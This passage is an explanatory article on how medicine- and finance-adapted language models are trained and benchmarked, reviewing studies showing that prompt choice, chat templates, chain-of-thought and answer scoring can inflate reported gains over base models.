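# Evaluating language models adapted to medicine and finance: how to design the benchmarks and avoid overstating the gains

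## What is a domain-adapted language model, and how is it tested?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers train it on an enormous mixture of web pages, books and code, and by predicting one word after another it can then answer questions or summarise documents. A domain-adapted language model starts out as one of these general models and then goes through further training on material from a single field, such as medical papers or company accounts. The general model at the start is its base model, or backbone. Google's MedGemma, for instance, is a family of medical models, and its first generation has Gemma 3, a general family from the same company, as its base. (Engineers also use "base model" for a model that has had no training in following instructions. That is a different sense of the term.)

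The usual claim for an adapted model is that it answers more questions in its field correctly than a general one does.

### How developers adapt a model

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Adapting the model to a domain means adjusting those weights further or adding new ones.

Continued pretraining repeats a model's original training process on a large body of text from one field. The text has no questions or answers marked, and training shifts the weights so that each actual next word becomes more probable. This mainly changes the model's stock of facts and vocabulary. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of PMC-LLaMA, whose developers took a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and trained it on five passes through 4.9 million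 articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Developers can also use text from outside journals, such as the 3.5 million patient records used for EHR-R1, according to *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example questions paired with the answers the developers want. It mainly changes how the model responds, including the format, the tone and whether it reasons step by step before answering. Physicians are the best source of those answers but also the most expensive, so many developers have a stronger general model write them instead. The questions can come straight from exams. Google trained Med-PaLM 2 on a mix that included MedQA and MedMCQA, two collections of medical exam questions that also supply the field's standard tests. The training and test questions are separate, but a model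 trained on thousands of questions in the exam's format learns something about that format as well as about medicine.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper way to fine-tune. Full fine-tuning can move every weight. LoRA freezes them all and trains small added matrices, so what changes is only the addition. Wang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *FinLoRA*, a study of the method on financial tasks, write the adapted weights as

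W = W₀ + γBA

Here W₀ is a block of original weights with d rows and k columns, B is a matrix with d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Keeping r, the rank, small reduces the number of values to train. With r = 8, the value Wang and colleagues used, a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs 65,536 new numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would adjust. Because W₀ doesn't change, removing the added term restores the base model.

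Reinforcement learning requires a way to score the model's answers, but no written example answers. The model produces an answer, a rule or another model assigns it a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward can simply depend on whether the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, as it did for the medical model AlphaMed. Most developers apply reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, as Google did with MedGemma.

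Ren and colleagues also cover methods that raise scores without changing the model's weights, such as a better prompt, a vote among several attempts at the same question, or a search of medical literature before the model replies. These methods work on any model, adapted or not, so a developer who applies them only to the adapted model and credits the whole improvement to the training overstates its effect.

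### Why adapt a model when the general ones are so strong?

The strongest general models run on their owners' servers, so a hospital that uses one usually has to send patient data outside its own systems. Banks face the same problem with client account data. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists confidential data, legal risk and strict regulation among the features that finance and healthcare share.

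Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Google released one such model, MedGemma 1.5, in January 2026. It has 4 billion weights, and heise online's *AI Models for Medicine* points out that a hospital or doctor's office can run it on its own computers, so health data need not pass through a cloud service. Google Research's *MedGemma* announcement promises developers full control over privacy, infrastructure and modifications.

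Cost is another reason to fine-tune an existing model. BloombergGPT, the financial model that Bloomberg trained from scratch, reportedly took 53 days and $2.7 million to train, according to Wang and colleagues, who did their own fine-tuning of open-weight models on four graphics cards. Small models are cheaper to run as well as to train. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point most forcefully. It calls for replacing giant general-purpose models with networks of small specialist models on phones and local machines, largely to save energy. The paper is a work of advocacy, but its cost argument doesn't depend on the rest of its proposal.

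Companies keep releasing medical models of this kind. On 3 December 2026 Google released MedGemma 2 for developers of clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices (Mohta and Golden, 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2*). It is built on Gemma 4 and comes in two sizes, one for hospital servers and one for phones, tablets and laptops (Faisal, 2026, *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*). A compressed build of the smaller model takes up 4 to 5 gigabytes. Google has published no accuracy scores for that build, although it is the version most likely to end up on a clinic's phone. A few days later Yesil (2026), in *Ant Group Open-Sources Afu Medical Models*, described the release of weights from LingSante-3.1, the models behind a Chinese health app with 150 million users.

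The familiar financial models are older. PIXIU is a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 136,000 financial examples, and FinGPT uses LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA and other open models on about 50,000. BloombergGPT is often listed with them, but Bloomberg trained it from scratch, so there is no base model to measure its gain against.

Privacy, cost and local control are good reasons to run a small open-weight model, but they don't by themselves justify adapting one. Plain Gemma 4 will run on the same hospital server as MedGemma 2, keep the data on site and cost about as much in electricity. Its licence is also looser. Faisal notes that Gemma 4 is under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, while MedGemma 2 carries Google's own health terms and a prohibited-use policy. The case for the adapted model therefore depends on whether it does the work better than its base model, which has to be tested.

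### What the tests look like

In medicine the most familiar test is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. One describes a 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, who has had burning on urination for a day but has no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. The model must choose the best treatment from ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline and nitrofurantoin. It scores a point only if it picks nitrofurantoin, the correct answer.

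MedQA no longer distinguishes between the very best systems. In September 2026, Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, became the first to answer every question correctly (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Developers of small open-weight models still report MedQA scores because their models have room to improve on it.

MedMCQA does the same with questions from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA gives the model the abstract of a research paper and a question the paper set out to answer. The model must reply yes, no or maybe, so the benchmark tests reading more than memory. MMLU is a general test across 57 subjects, six of which are medical or closely related, including anatomy and professional medicine. Developers usually report scores on those six separately.

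Financial tests lean on documents and arithmetic. FinQA consists of questions that experts wrote about the earnings reports of large American companies. A typical one asks for the percentage change in some item between two years, and the model has to find both figures, often in a table, and do the sum. Wang and colleagues built a similar test from company filings, and one of their questions shows how a model can go wrong. It asks for the 2023 equity multiplier of Travelers, an insurance company. The equity multiplier is total assets divided by shareholders' equity. The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, put 1,209,000,000 on top of the fraction, apparently because that number had a label containing the word "equity". Total assets were 125,978,000,000, and the fine-tuned version found them. (The reference answer has a problem of its own: it divides by 249,210,000,000, and a company's equity can't normally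 exceed its assets, so somebody has probably misplaced a digit.)

FinBen combines 36 datasets covering 24 tasks, from judging the sentiment of financial news to forecasting share prices, so an average score across all of them mixes very different abilities. Many financial studies also use questions from the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exams, a professional qualification for investment analysts. Questions at Levels II and III come with a long case to read. Wang and colleagues found their exam questions online and could not release them because of copyright, so other teams cannot rerun exactly the same test.

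| Question set | Number of questions | Format |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | Exam question with four or five options |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 (validation portion) | Exam question with four options |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | Abstract and question; yes, no or maybe |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 1,089 of 15,908 | Four options |
| FinQA | 8,281, of which 1,147 for testing | Report text and table; a calculated answer |
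| FinBen | 36 datasets | Mixed |
| CFA Levels I, II and III, in *FinLoRA* | 90, 77 and 78 for testing | Exam question; exact match with the answer key |

The standard measure for multiple-choice sets is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Random guessing scores 20% on average with five options and 25% with four, and MedQA exists in both versions. Ren and colleagues use five options in their comparison of medical models and Google uses four for MedGemma, so their MedQA scores are not directly comparable. Each question also changes accuracy more in a smaller set, by 1.3 percentage points on the Level II exam compared with less than 0.1 on MedQA.

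The score also depends on how the tester prompts the model. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only the question and its options, perhaps with a line of instruction. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few worked examples before the question, typically three to five questions with their answers. The examples show the model what kind of reply to give without changing its weights. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For the pregnant patient, that might mean identifying a simple bladder infection, ruling out the drugs that are risky in pregnancy, and then choosing a letter. A tester can combine few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting by including worked reasoning in the examples. The same model can get noticeably different scores under these conditions, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

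### Why the errors matter, and where the gains come from

Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, even though some errors do much more harm than others. A wrong dose can injure a patient, and a wrong figure in a company's accounts can affect a loan decision or end up in a regulatory filing. For the pregnant woman in the MedQA question, ampicillin is a poor choice because the bacteria are often resistant to it, while doxycycline can harm the developing baby's teeth and bones, yet each counts as one wrong answer. So does the base model's answer to the Travelers question, a fraction about a hundred times smaller than the reference answer. A high score is therefore not enough to justify using a model on patients. Yesil makes a related point about LingSante, that publishing the weights does not meet the regulatory requirements for clinical use.

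Because errors are so serious in hospitals and banks, both have good reason to want any improvement adaptation can offer and to ask whether it is real. The scores in Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* show why that is hard to tell. On MedQA, the base model, Gemma 3 27B, scores 74.9%. The text-only MedGemma 27B scores 87.7%, or 89.8% in a "best-of-5" setting that draws on five attempts at each question, so the gain is 12.8 or 14.9 points depending on the setting. Google notes that all the MedGemma 27B results used test-time scaling, which is extra computation when answering, but has no such note for the base model. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation.

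The smaller model's results are more mixed. MedGemma 4B scores 64.4% on MedQA, against 50.7% for its base model, but does worse than the base on questions about patient records, 67.6% against 70.9%. It also gains four points on AfriMed-QA, a set of African medical questions, but that test set has 25 questions, so the gain is a single question.

The small MedGemma 2 model scores 82.3% on MedQA, against 69.1% for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). But the two have different base models, and some of the 13-point gain may come from Gemma 4 being better at medical questions than Gemma 3 before either was adapted. Google does compare the larger MedGemma 2 with its own base model on MedAgentBench, a test of using medical software tools, where it leads by five points, 86.3% to 81.3%. The two gains can't be compared directly because the tests and model sizes differ,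 but comparing a model with its own base helps show buyers how much of a reported gain comes from the adaptation.

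## Which comparison and which prompts show what adaptation added?

Comparing an adapted model with its base model isn't enough if the prompt suits only one of them. When the adapted model's developer writes the prompt, the base model is usually the one that loses points, even if the developer didn't intend it.

### Twelve medical models against their own base models

Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They compared ten medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and two medical vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, each with the general model it was adapted from. The models in each pair have the same architecture and number of weights, so they differ only in their medical training. The researchers tested the language models on thirteen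 sets of medical knowledge questions, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, and eight sets that draw on real clinical notes. The clinical tasks include deciding from a patient's note whether the patient has asthma and working out what an abbreviation in a note stands for. They tested the vision-language models on eight sets of questions about medical images.

The audit classifies all of these models as examples of continued pretraining, which is a little imprecise. Meditron and BioMistral were trained on PubMed articles, but the training of Clinical-Camel and the Med42 models relied heavily on conversations and question-answer pairs, which is closer to supervised fine-tuning.

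Jeong and colleagues also reviewed the original claims for the nine model families. The developers of OpenBioLLM, Clinical-Camel and BioMedGPT-LM had published no comparison with the base model. Clinical-Camel had been compared with GPT-4, which may help someone choosing between the two but doesn't show what the medical training did. The other six families had been compared with their base models, but none of their developers had searched for the prompt that best suited each model. Most used one fixed prompt for everything, while BioMistral's and Meditron's developers made some allowance for prompt choice, but not a full one. Nobody had tested whether any of the gains were larger than chance would produce.

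The audit's remedy for the fixed prompt is a search, which goes like this:

1. Define a small grammar of ways to lay out a multiple-choice question. The question itself never changes. What varies is the header above the options ("Options", "Choices" or nothing), the capitals, the punctuation after each header, the brackets around the option letters and the spacing.
2. Draw 10 layouts at random from the grammar and add one hand-written default, which makes 11.
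3. Draw 10 different sets of three worked examples from the training questions. Combined with the 11 layouts, these give 110 candidate prompts.
4. Run the model with all 110 on validation questions, which are separate from the test questions, using at most 500 of them. Keep the candidate with the highest accuracy.
5. Use that prompt on the test questions. Then run the search again for the other model in the pair.

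The zero-shot setting has no examples to choose, so the auditors searched only over the 11 layouts. If a model's developers had published a complete prompt format for multiple-choice questions, as BioMistral's had, the auditors kept it and searched only over the examples.

Nine of the thirteen knowledge sets are MMLU subjects with only 11 to 33 validation questions each, which makes the prompt search unreliable. Picking the best of 110 prompts on 11 questions is mostly luck. This affects both models alike, so it shouldn't favour either, but it adds noise to the comparison.

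### What the audit found

For each pair of models and each question set, Jeong and colleagues computed the relative accuracy, which is the medical model's accuracy minus its base model's. They resampled the test questions to get a 95% confidence interval for this difference, and counted a win if the interval lay entirely above zero, a loss if it lay entirely below, and a statistical tie otherwise. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses on the knowledge questions.

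| Medical model | Base model | Zero-shot | Three examples | After fine-tuning both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 7.7 / 69.2 / 23.1 | 30.8 / 69.2 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| Meditron 70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 / 61.5 / 38.5 | 0 / 69.2 / 30.8 | 75 / 25 / 0 |
| Clinical-Camel 70B | Llama 2 70B | 27.3 / 63.6 / 9.1 | 0 / 63.6 / 36.4 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 8B | 0 / 46.2 / 53.8 | 7.7 / 61.5 / 30.8 | 25 / 75 / 0 |
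| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 7B | 0 / 69.2 / 30.8 | 0 / 23.1 / 76.9 | 75 / 25 / 0 |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 30.8 / 69.2 / 0 | 46.2 / 53.8 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0 / 15.4 / 84.6 | 0 / 7.7 / 92.3 | 75 / 25 / 0 |
| All seven | | 9.0 / 56.2 / 34.8 | 12.4 / 49.4 / 38.2 | 53.8 / 46.2 / 0 |

(The three Med42 models are missing because their developers had trained them on these same question sets.)

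The zero-shot win rate was 9.0% (8 of 89 comparisons), with 31 losses. Only BioMistral won more often than it lost in both prompting settings, but its absolute scores were low.

The medical models did no better on clinical notes, where medical training should have helped. With no examples in the prompt, the ten models won 28.0% of comparisons, tied 36.0% and lost 36.0%. With three examples, they won 26.7%, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. The vision-language models performed almost the same as their base models, with one win, three losses and twelve ties when given no examples.

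Med42-v1 and Clinical-Camel were exceptions on the clinical notes. With no examples, Med42-v1 won on 75% of the sets and Clinical-Camel on 87.5%, with no losses and gains of 20 points or more on full-length notes. But both started from Llama 2 70B, a model without instruction training, which may continue the text of a question instead of answering it. Once Llama 2 had three worked examples to copy, Clinical-Camel won on none of the three remaining sets and lost on two, so much of its zero-shot gain probably came from learning to answer questions at all. Med42-v1 kept its lead on two of the three, so its training may have added something more on those sets.

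The loss rate also depends on how the auditors scored answers. In their main results, a model writes freely and its text must match exactly one option, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so a model that repeats the whole list of options scores nothing. The auditors also ran everything with constrained decoding, which allows the model to output only an option letter. This cut the zero-shot loss rate on knowledge questions from 34.8% to 14.6% and raised the win rate to 16.9%. Much of the apparent damage from medical training was therefore to the form of the answers. Medical training still showed no clear benefit, since 68.5% of comparisons were ties.

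### How the same models can seem to win

Jeong and colleagues then deliberately repeated the comparison with a flawed method. They chose the prompt for the medical model alone, gave it to both models, and counted the one with the higher raw accuracy as the winner. With the same models and test questions, the medical models' zero-shot win rate on knowledge questions rose from 9.0% (8 wins) to 74.2% (66 wins). It rose from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes and from 6.3% to 62.5% on image questions.

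Part of that jump occurs only because ties disappear. Raw accuracies are almost never identical, so two equally good models would each "win" about half the time. LLaVA-Med, one of the vision-language models, shows this effect. With three examples and a separately chosen prompt for each model, its win rate rises from 12.5% to 62.5% when the significance test is dropped, and its losses rise too.

The choice of prompt explains the rest of the apparent gain, most clearly for Clinical-Camel. When the auditors gave each model three examples and its own prompt and applied a significance test, Clinical-Camel won on none of the knowledge sets and lost on 36.4%. When they kept the significance test but gave both models Clinical-Camel's preferred prompt, it won on 54.5% and lost on none.

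The two prompts behind this reversal are hard to tell apart. These are the ones the search chose for the clinical knowledge questions in MMLU, with a question about what the body turns glucose into during glycolysis as the example:

| Part of the prompt | Chosen for Clinical-Camel 70B | Chosen for Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | Choose one option from A to D | The same, word for word |
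| Header before the question | "Question" between double asterisks, then an equals sign | Three hash signs, "Question", then a colon |
| Options | (A) to (D), one to a line | The same |
| Header before the answer | "Answer" between double asterisks, then an equals sign | Three hash signs, "Answer", then a colon |

The worked examples may differ as well, but nothing in the layout changes the meaning. Even so, an equals sign can affect whether a model answers a question about glycolysis correctly, because the model predicts the next word from every character before it. Which characters usually come before a good answer depends on the text the model trained on. Further training changes this, so an adapted model and its base can easily have different best prompts.

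The effect also occurs outside medicine. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search engines. Developers may supply their own prompts for this leaderboard. When one model gets its best prompt and all the others keep the default, that model's rank changes noticeably. A developer can therefore distort the ranking just by tuning the prompt for their own model.

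### When both models go through fine-tuning

Many hospitals and banks would fine-tune whatever model they picked on their own task, so they need to know whether an adapted model is a better starting point than a general one. Jeong and colleagues also tested this for medical models in their audit. They applied LoRA to both models in each pair, using the training portion of each question set, and chose the rank and learning rate separately for each model on validation data. They left out the MMLU subjects, which have only five training questions each.

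On knowledge questions the medical models now won 53.8% of comparisons and lost none, but the average gain was only 1.6 points of accuracy. BioMedGPT-LM, which had lost almost everywhere under prompting, won on three of four sets. So the models had learned something useful from the extra medical text that prompting alone hadn't brought out. Models with newer bases won less often. The two OpenBioLLM models, built on Llama 3, won 50% and 25% of comparisons, while both Meditrons, built on Llama 2, won 75%. One likely reason is that general models already train on PubMed text, which leaves less for the medical versions to learn.

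On clinical notes, the medical models tied 90.7% of the comparisons after fine-tuning, won 6.7% and lost 2.7%. Both kinds of model did well on these tasks after fine-tuning. On images, the medical models won one comparison in six, lost one in six and tied the rest, but this result covers only two models and three question sets.

The audit's medical models all date from 2023 and 2024, so its results may not apply to newer ones. Some newer models do better against their bases. Ren and colleagues report relative gains of about 17% for MedGemma 4B and 20% for BioMed-R1 8B, although an unadapted Qwen3 8B had the highest average in their comparison. A tie in the audit is also weak evidence that adaptation added nothing, because some test sets have 100 questions, or even 25, and a real gain of a few points would usually come out as a tie on those. Jeong and colleagues also didn't test full fine-tuning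 or open-ended questions. These limits don't make the older claims reliable. The audit's best-supported finding is that the evaluation method can greatly change the result, since the auditors got both 9.0% and 74.2% from the same models.

### Plain text or chat format?

The audit varied headers and examples, but for most current models a bigger layout choice is whether to use the chat template. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A tester can include these markers or send the question as plain text, as if the model were completing a document.

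In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) describe five financial models from the company Dragon LLM. They reformatted every benchmark to fit each model's chat template because people will use the finished models in conversation. They usually found little difference between plain text and chat format, but the gap was large on HumanEval, a test of writing computer code. Qwen3 32B scored 0.37 with plain text and 0.88 in chat format, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.66 and 0.78.

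Their own results show how badly a mixed comparison could mislead. The financial version of Qwen3 32B scores 0.50 on HumanEval, far below the base model's 0.88. But the base model scores only 0.37 when tested in plain text, and comparing 0.50 with that score would have suggested that financial training improves coding.

The worked examples need the same care. In a small experiment, *Measured or Real?* (2026) tests Llama 3.2 3B on school science questions with four wordings of the prompt. With no examples, the model scores about 0.88 under all four. With two solved examples pasted into the same block of text as the question, it scores between 0.75 and 0.78 under three wordings and 0.366 under the fourth. When the same two examples appear as earlier turns in the conversation, it scores about 0.895 under every wording. A tester who saw only the pasted version would conclude that examples hurt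 this model.

Chat format is not always the better choice. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that the chat template lowered accuracy on all six models in a 200-question sample of mathematics problems, typically by a substantial amount. The safe course is to use validation data to decide, separately for each model, whether to apply the template.

This matters most when the adapted model is a chat model and its base is not, as with Clinical-Camel and Llama 2. For such pairs, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) runs each model in its native format for the main comparison, then adds two control runs in which the untuned model gets the chat template and the tuned one gets plain text. If the template alone closes most of the gap, training explains less of it than the main comparison suggests. For a medical pair, the same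 control runs would help to separate medical knowledge from practice at answering questions.

### Chain of thought can reverse the result

The audit's search space included no chain-of-thought prompts, so every model had to answer directly. The audit doesn't show whether a medical model would pull ahead of or fall behind the model it is compared with if both could reason first.

Le, Gong and colleagues (2025) ran the necessary combinations on PubMedQA in *Instruction Tuning and CoT Prompting for Contextual Medical QA with LLMs*. They fine-tuned four general models on the benchmark's training questions with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning, both with a direct prompt and with chain of thought. This table shows the accuracies. The last column compares the better of the two prompts before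 fine-tuning with the better of the two after.

| Model | Direct prompt | Chain of thought | Change, best prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.6 → 71.4 | 62.0 → 72.8 | +8.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4 → 78.6 | 78.4 → 78.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2 → 71.0 | 67.6 → 70.2 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.8 → 68.8 | 72.8 → 67.4 | −4.0 |

With the direct prompt, fine-tuning helps all four models. With chain of thought, it helps the two smallest and hurts the other two, including Qwen2.5 14B. A developer who tested that model only with the direct prompt would report a gain of 3 points. But the untuned model scores 72.8% with chain of thought, which is higher than the fine-tuned model scores with either prompt.

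The F1 score shows the same pattern. Under chain of thought, Qwen2.5 14B's F1 falls from 0.676 to 0.609 after fine-tuning. F1 combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds, and does the same for "no" and "maybe". It is needed on PubMedQA because the three answers are not equally common.

Le and colleagues ran no significance tests. The scores move in steps of 0.2 points, as they would on 500 questions, so the 0.2-point change for Llama 3.3 70B is a single question. They call the gains from fine-tuning consistent across models, but two of the eight cases contradict this. The reason for the 5.4-point drop is uncertain. They write in one place that the chain-of-thought training covered the reasoning and the answer, and in another that they had no reasoning to train on. If the training examples had little or no reasoning, the model may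 have learned to skip it. Even so, the drop is large enough to take seriously, and an evaluation with one prompt would have missed it.

### When reasoning helps

Chain of thought takes more compute, so a benchmark designer will want to know whether it is worth including. The evidence is mixed, and much of the disagreement seems to come from how testers handle the output.

In finance, Okochi, Sim and Okada (2026), in *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs*, tested two general models with reasoning switched on and off, using a Japanese benchmark that includes exam questions for financial qualifications. Turning reasoning on raised the score of Qwen3 14B from 66.50 to 71.04 and that of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 61.17 to 66.93.

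Okochi and colleagues adapted Qwen3 and gpt-oss to Japanese finance by continued pretraining and then supervised fine-tuning, and the adapted versions reason before they answer. The adapted Qwen3 scores 71.78, a gain of 0.74 points over the general model with reasoning on, which is the comparison they rightly stress. The gain would be 5.28 points, about seven times as large, if the general model had reasoning off. The adapted gpt-oss gains 5.57 points over its general model with reasoning on and would gain 11.33 with it off, so it seems to have benefited from the training in either comparison.

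Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025) collected 12,751 questions from Spanish exams for doctors, nurses and other health professionals for *HEAD-QA v2*, and tested four general models on them. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered every model's accuracy in both English and Spanish. In English, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 70.43% to 69.13% and Mixtral 8x7B from 70.59% to 67.08%. Worked examples changed accuracy very little.

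But chain of thought also produced more questions with no usable answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, their share rose from 0.39% to 5.55%. If the accuracy figure counts them as wrong, the model was right on 73.2% of the questions it answered with chain of thought and 70.7% without. The unanswered questions may have been harder, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the model may have reasoned well enough and then failed to put its answer in the short structured format the testers required.

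Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, found a larger drop in accuracy with a medical model. On MedMCQA, the 4B version of MedGemma scored 47.6% when it answered directly and 41.9% with chain of thought. Reasoning changed the outcome on 1,262 of the 4,183 questions, from right to wrong on 750 and wrong to right on 512. With three worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was lower still, at 35.7%, and the model's answers clustered on particular letters.

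They conclude that prompting techniques from general models do not carry over to medical ones. Their experiment can't support that, because they never ran the base model, Gemma, under the same prompts, and it might drop just as far. They also stopped every answer at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which leaves little room to discuss four options. In the Japanese study, accuracy kept rising until the reasoning reached about 1,024 tokens and then levelled off. That figure won't transfer exactly to other models and subjects, but some of MedGemma's loss may come from the limit. Okochi and colleagues also found that cutting off a model's reasoning and demanding an answer lowered scores by several points, even when the reasoning was about as long as the model would have written anyway. It is better to set the limit high enough for both models to finish their answers.

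Evaluators can also avoid the formatting problem by not asking for a written answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the probabilities MedGemma gave to the letters A to D as its next word and took the most probable letter, much as the auditors did with constrained decoding. This raised the 4B model to 51.8%, above every prompt they tried. In *HEAD-QA v2*, a method with a similar name lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score from 83.15% to 54.15%. Correa-Guillén and colleagues instead scored the text of each option separately, so the model never saw the alternatives side by side. "Scored by log-probability" can mean either method, and a report should specify which.

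In the broadest test, *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) ran six general models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical, with five prompting methods. A plain restructured prompt averaged 61.4%, and adding chain of thought raised that to 66.2%. On a set of exam questions from the earlier version of HEAD-QA, chain of thought beat the standard prompt for all six models, though by as little as 0.1 points. Automatic searches for better instructions and examples averaged only 66.3% across the seven benchmarks, so a benchmark that includes chain of thought may need a much less exhaustive prompt search.

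With its best prompt instead of the standard one, the small Qwen3 4B gained 12.6 points, while o3 Mini gained 2.3. Most adapted models are small open-weight ones, so they and their base models are probably among the more sensitive to the choice of prompt.

### Models that always reason, and repeated attempts

OpenAI's o3 Mini gained little because it reasons before answering whether or not the prompt asks it to. Telling it to think step by step left its average almost unchanged, at 72.7% against 73.2%. On MedCalc-Bench, where the model must calculate a medical value from a patient's notes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0% with the standard prompt and o3 Mini scored 34.0%. With the best prompt for each, Claude was slightly ahead, 35.3% to 34.7%. Most of the gap under the standard prompt came from o3 Mini reasoning when Claude did not.

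The same thing can happen within a matched pair. Reinforcement learning often leaves a medical model reasoning at length, while its base model answers immediately unless prompted otherwise. If the test prompt asks for a direct answer, the measured gain from medical training then includes a benefit that the base model could have gotten from a prompt to reason. The reverse can happen when a developer fine-tunes a reasoning model on short answers and it stops reasoning. In either case, the fair comparison lets both models reason, with the same generous limit on length. Accuracy still can't show whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

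Self-consistency has the model answer each question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and takes a vote. Permutation voting, a related method, changes the order of the answer options each time. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried four orders on 1,000 questions and got 49.0% from the vote, against an average of 45.1% for a single order. This 3.9-point gain required no training, and it is larger than the average gain the auditors found from medical training after fine-tuning both sides.

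A benchmark should test both models with direct answers and chain of thought, both zero-shot. If either model lacks instruction training, the benchmark also needs worked examples, because otherwise it mostly measures whether that model has learned to reply. Voting is optional, and should be included only if both models get the same number of attempts. It multiplies the computation needed for each question and is most useful for estimating the best score a finished system could reach.

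### Is it realistic to tune a prompt for each model?

Doctors don't test 110 prompt layouts on 500 validation questions before typing a question into a chat window. Arguably, then, the audit compares models in a state most users never see, and a single sensible prompt for all models would be closer to real use. Jeong and colleagues concede that in a truly zero-shot situation there may be no validation questions to tune on. The search is also slow. For one model and one question set, 110 trials at 5 to 15 minutes each take roughly 9 to 28 hours on two to four graphics cards.

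Hospitals and banks also build tools on these models, and they write the prompt once, test it and leave it in place. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by staff of the software company SAP, describes tuning the prompt for each model as common practice in industry. The study compared five models on eight tasks, some of them internal to the company, before and after an automatic method improved the instructions for each model separately. The two rankings were only weakly related, averaging 0.23 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On a set of school mathematics problems, the best model after tuning was an open-weight one with 8 billion weights, which a buyer would have rejected based on the standard prompt.

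With only five models, a couple of swaps can change that figure a lot, and Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat their runs to measure how much it varies. They also did not name the models, which makes the result hard to check. It agrees with Aali and colleagues, who found that rankings changed on five of their seven benchmarks once each model had its best prompt.

A better reply, which doesn't depend on how companies behave, is that any fixed prompt will suit some models more than others. The objection therefore fails when the purpose is to find out what the medical training added. The prompt then has to favour neither side, and the most direct way to achieve that is to choose it separately for each model by the same procedure.

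The objection to tuning prompts is stronger when the purpose is to predict how a model will behave with people who type whatever comes to mind. Adaptation could make a model less sensitive to wording, and tuning each prompt would hide that benefit. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, using 16 general and medical models from the same families and rewordings of 200 medical questions, with ten candidates for each. Software checked that each rewording kept the original meaning, a judge model refined the selection, and a clinical expert audited it. Some medical models were among the most stable, but medical training had no consistent effect on stability.

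The same runs can serve both purposes, because the search gives each model a validation score for every layout. The tester can use each model's best-scoring layout for the fair comparison, and the average and worst scores indicate roughly what a careless user would get. If the adapted model leads its base on all three scores, the developer has a strong claim that adaptation helped. If it leads only under the prompt its developer wrote, the lead may be due to punctuation alone.

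## How can gains be measured alike across different base models?

Even when each model gets a fair prompt, a tester must still score its free-text answers and calculate the gain from two scores. The choices made at each step can change the result more than most medical training does. They matter most when comparing gains across base models, because Llama, Qwen and Gemma models phrase their answers differently and have different baseline scores.

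### Reading off the answer

There are four common ways to read a multiple-choice answer. With exact match, a program searches the reply for the correct option, or for a letter after a fixed phrase such as "Answer". Constrained decoding and log-probabilities skip the free text and take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. With a judge model, a second language model uses the question and the reference answer to mark the reply right or wrong.

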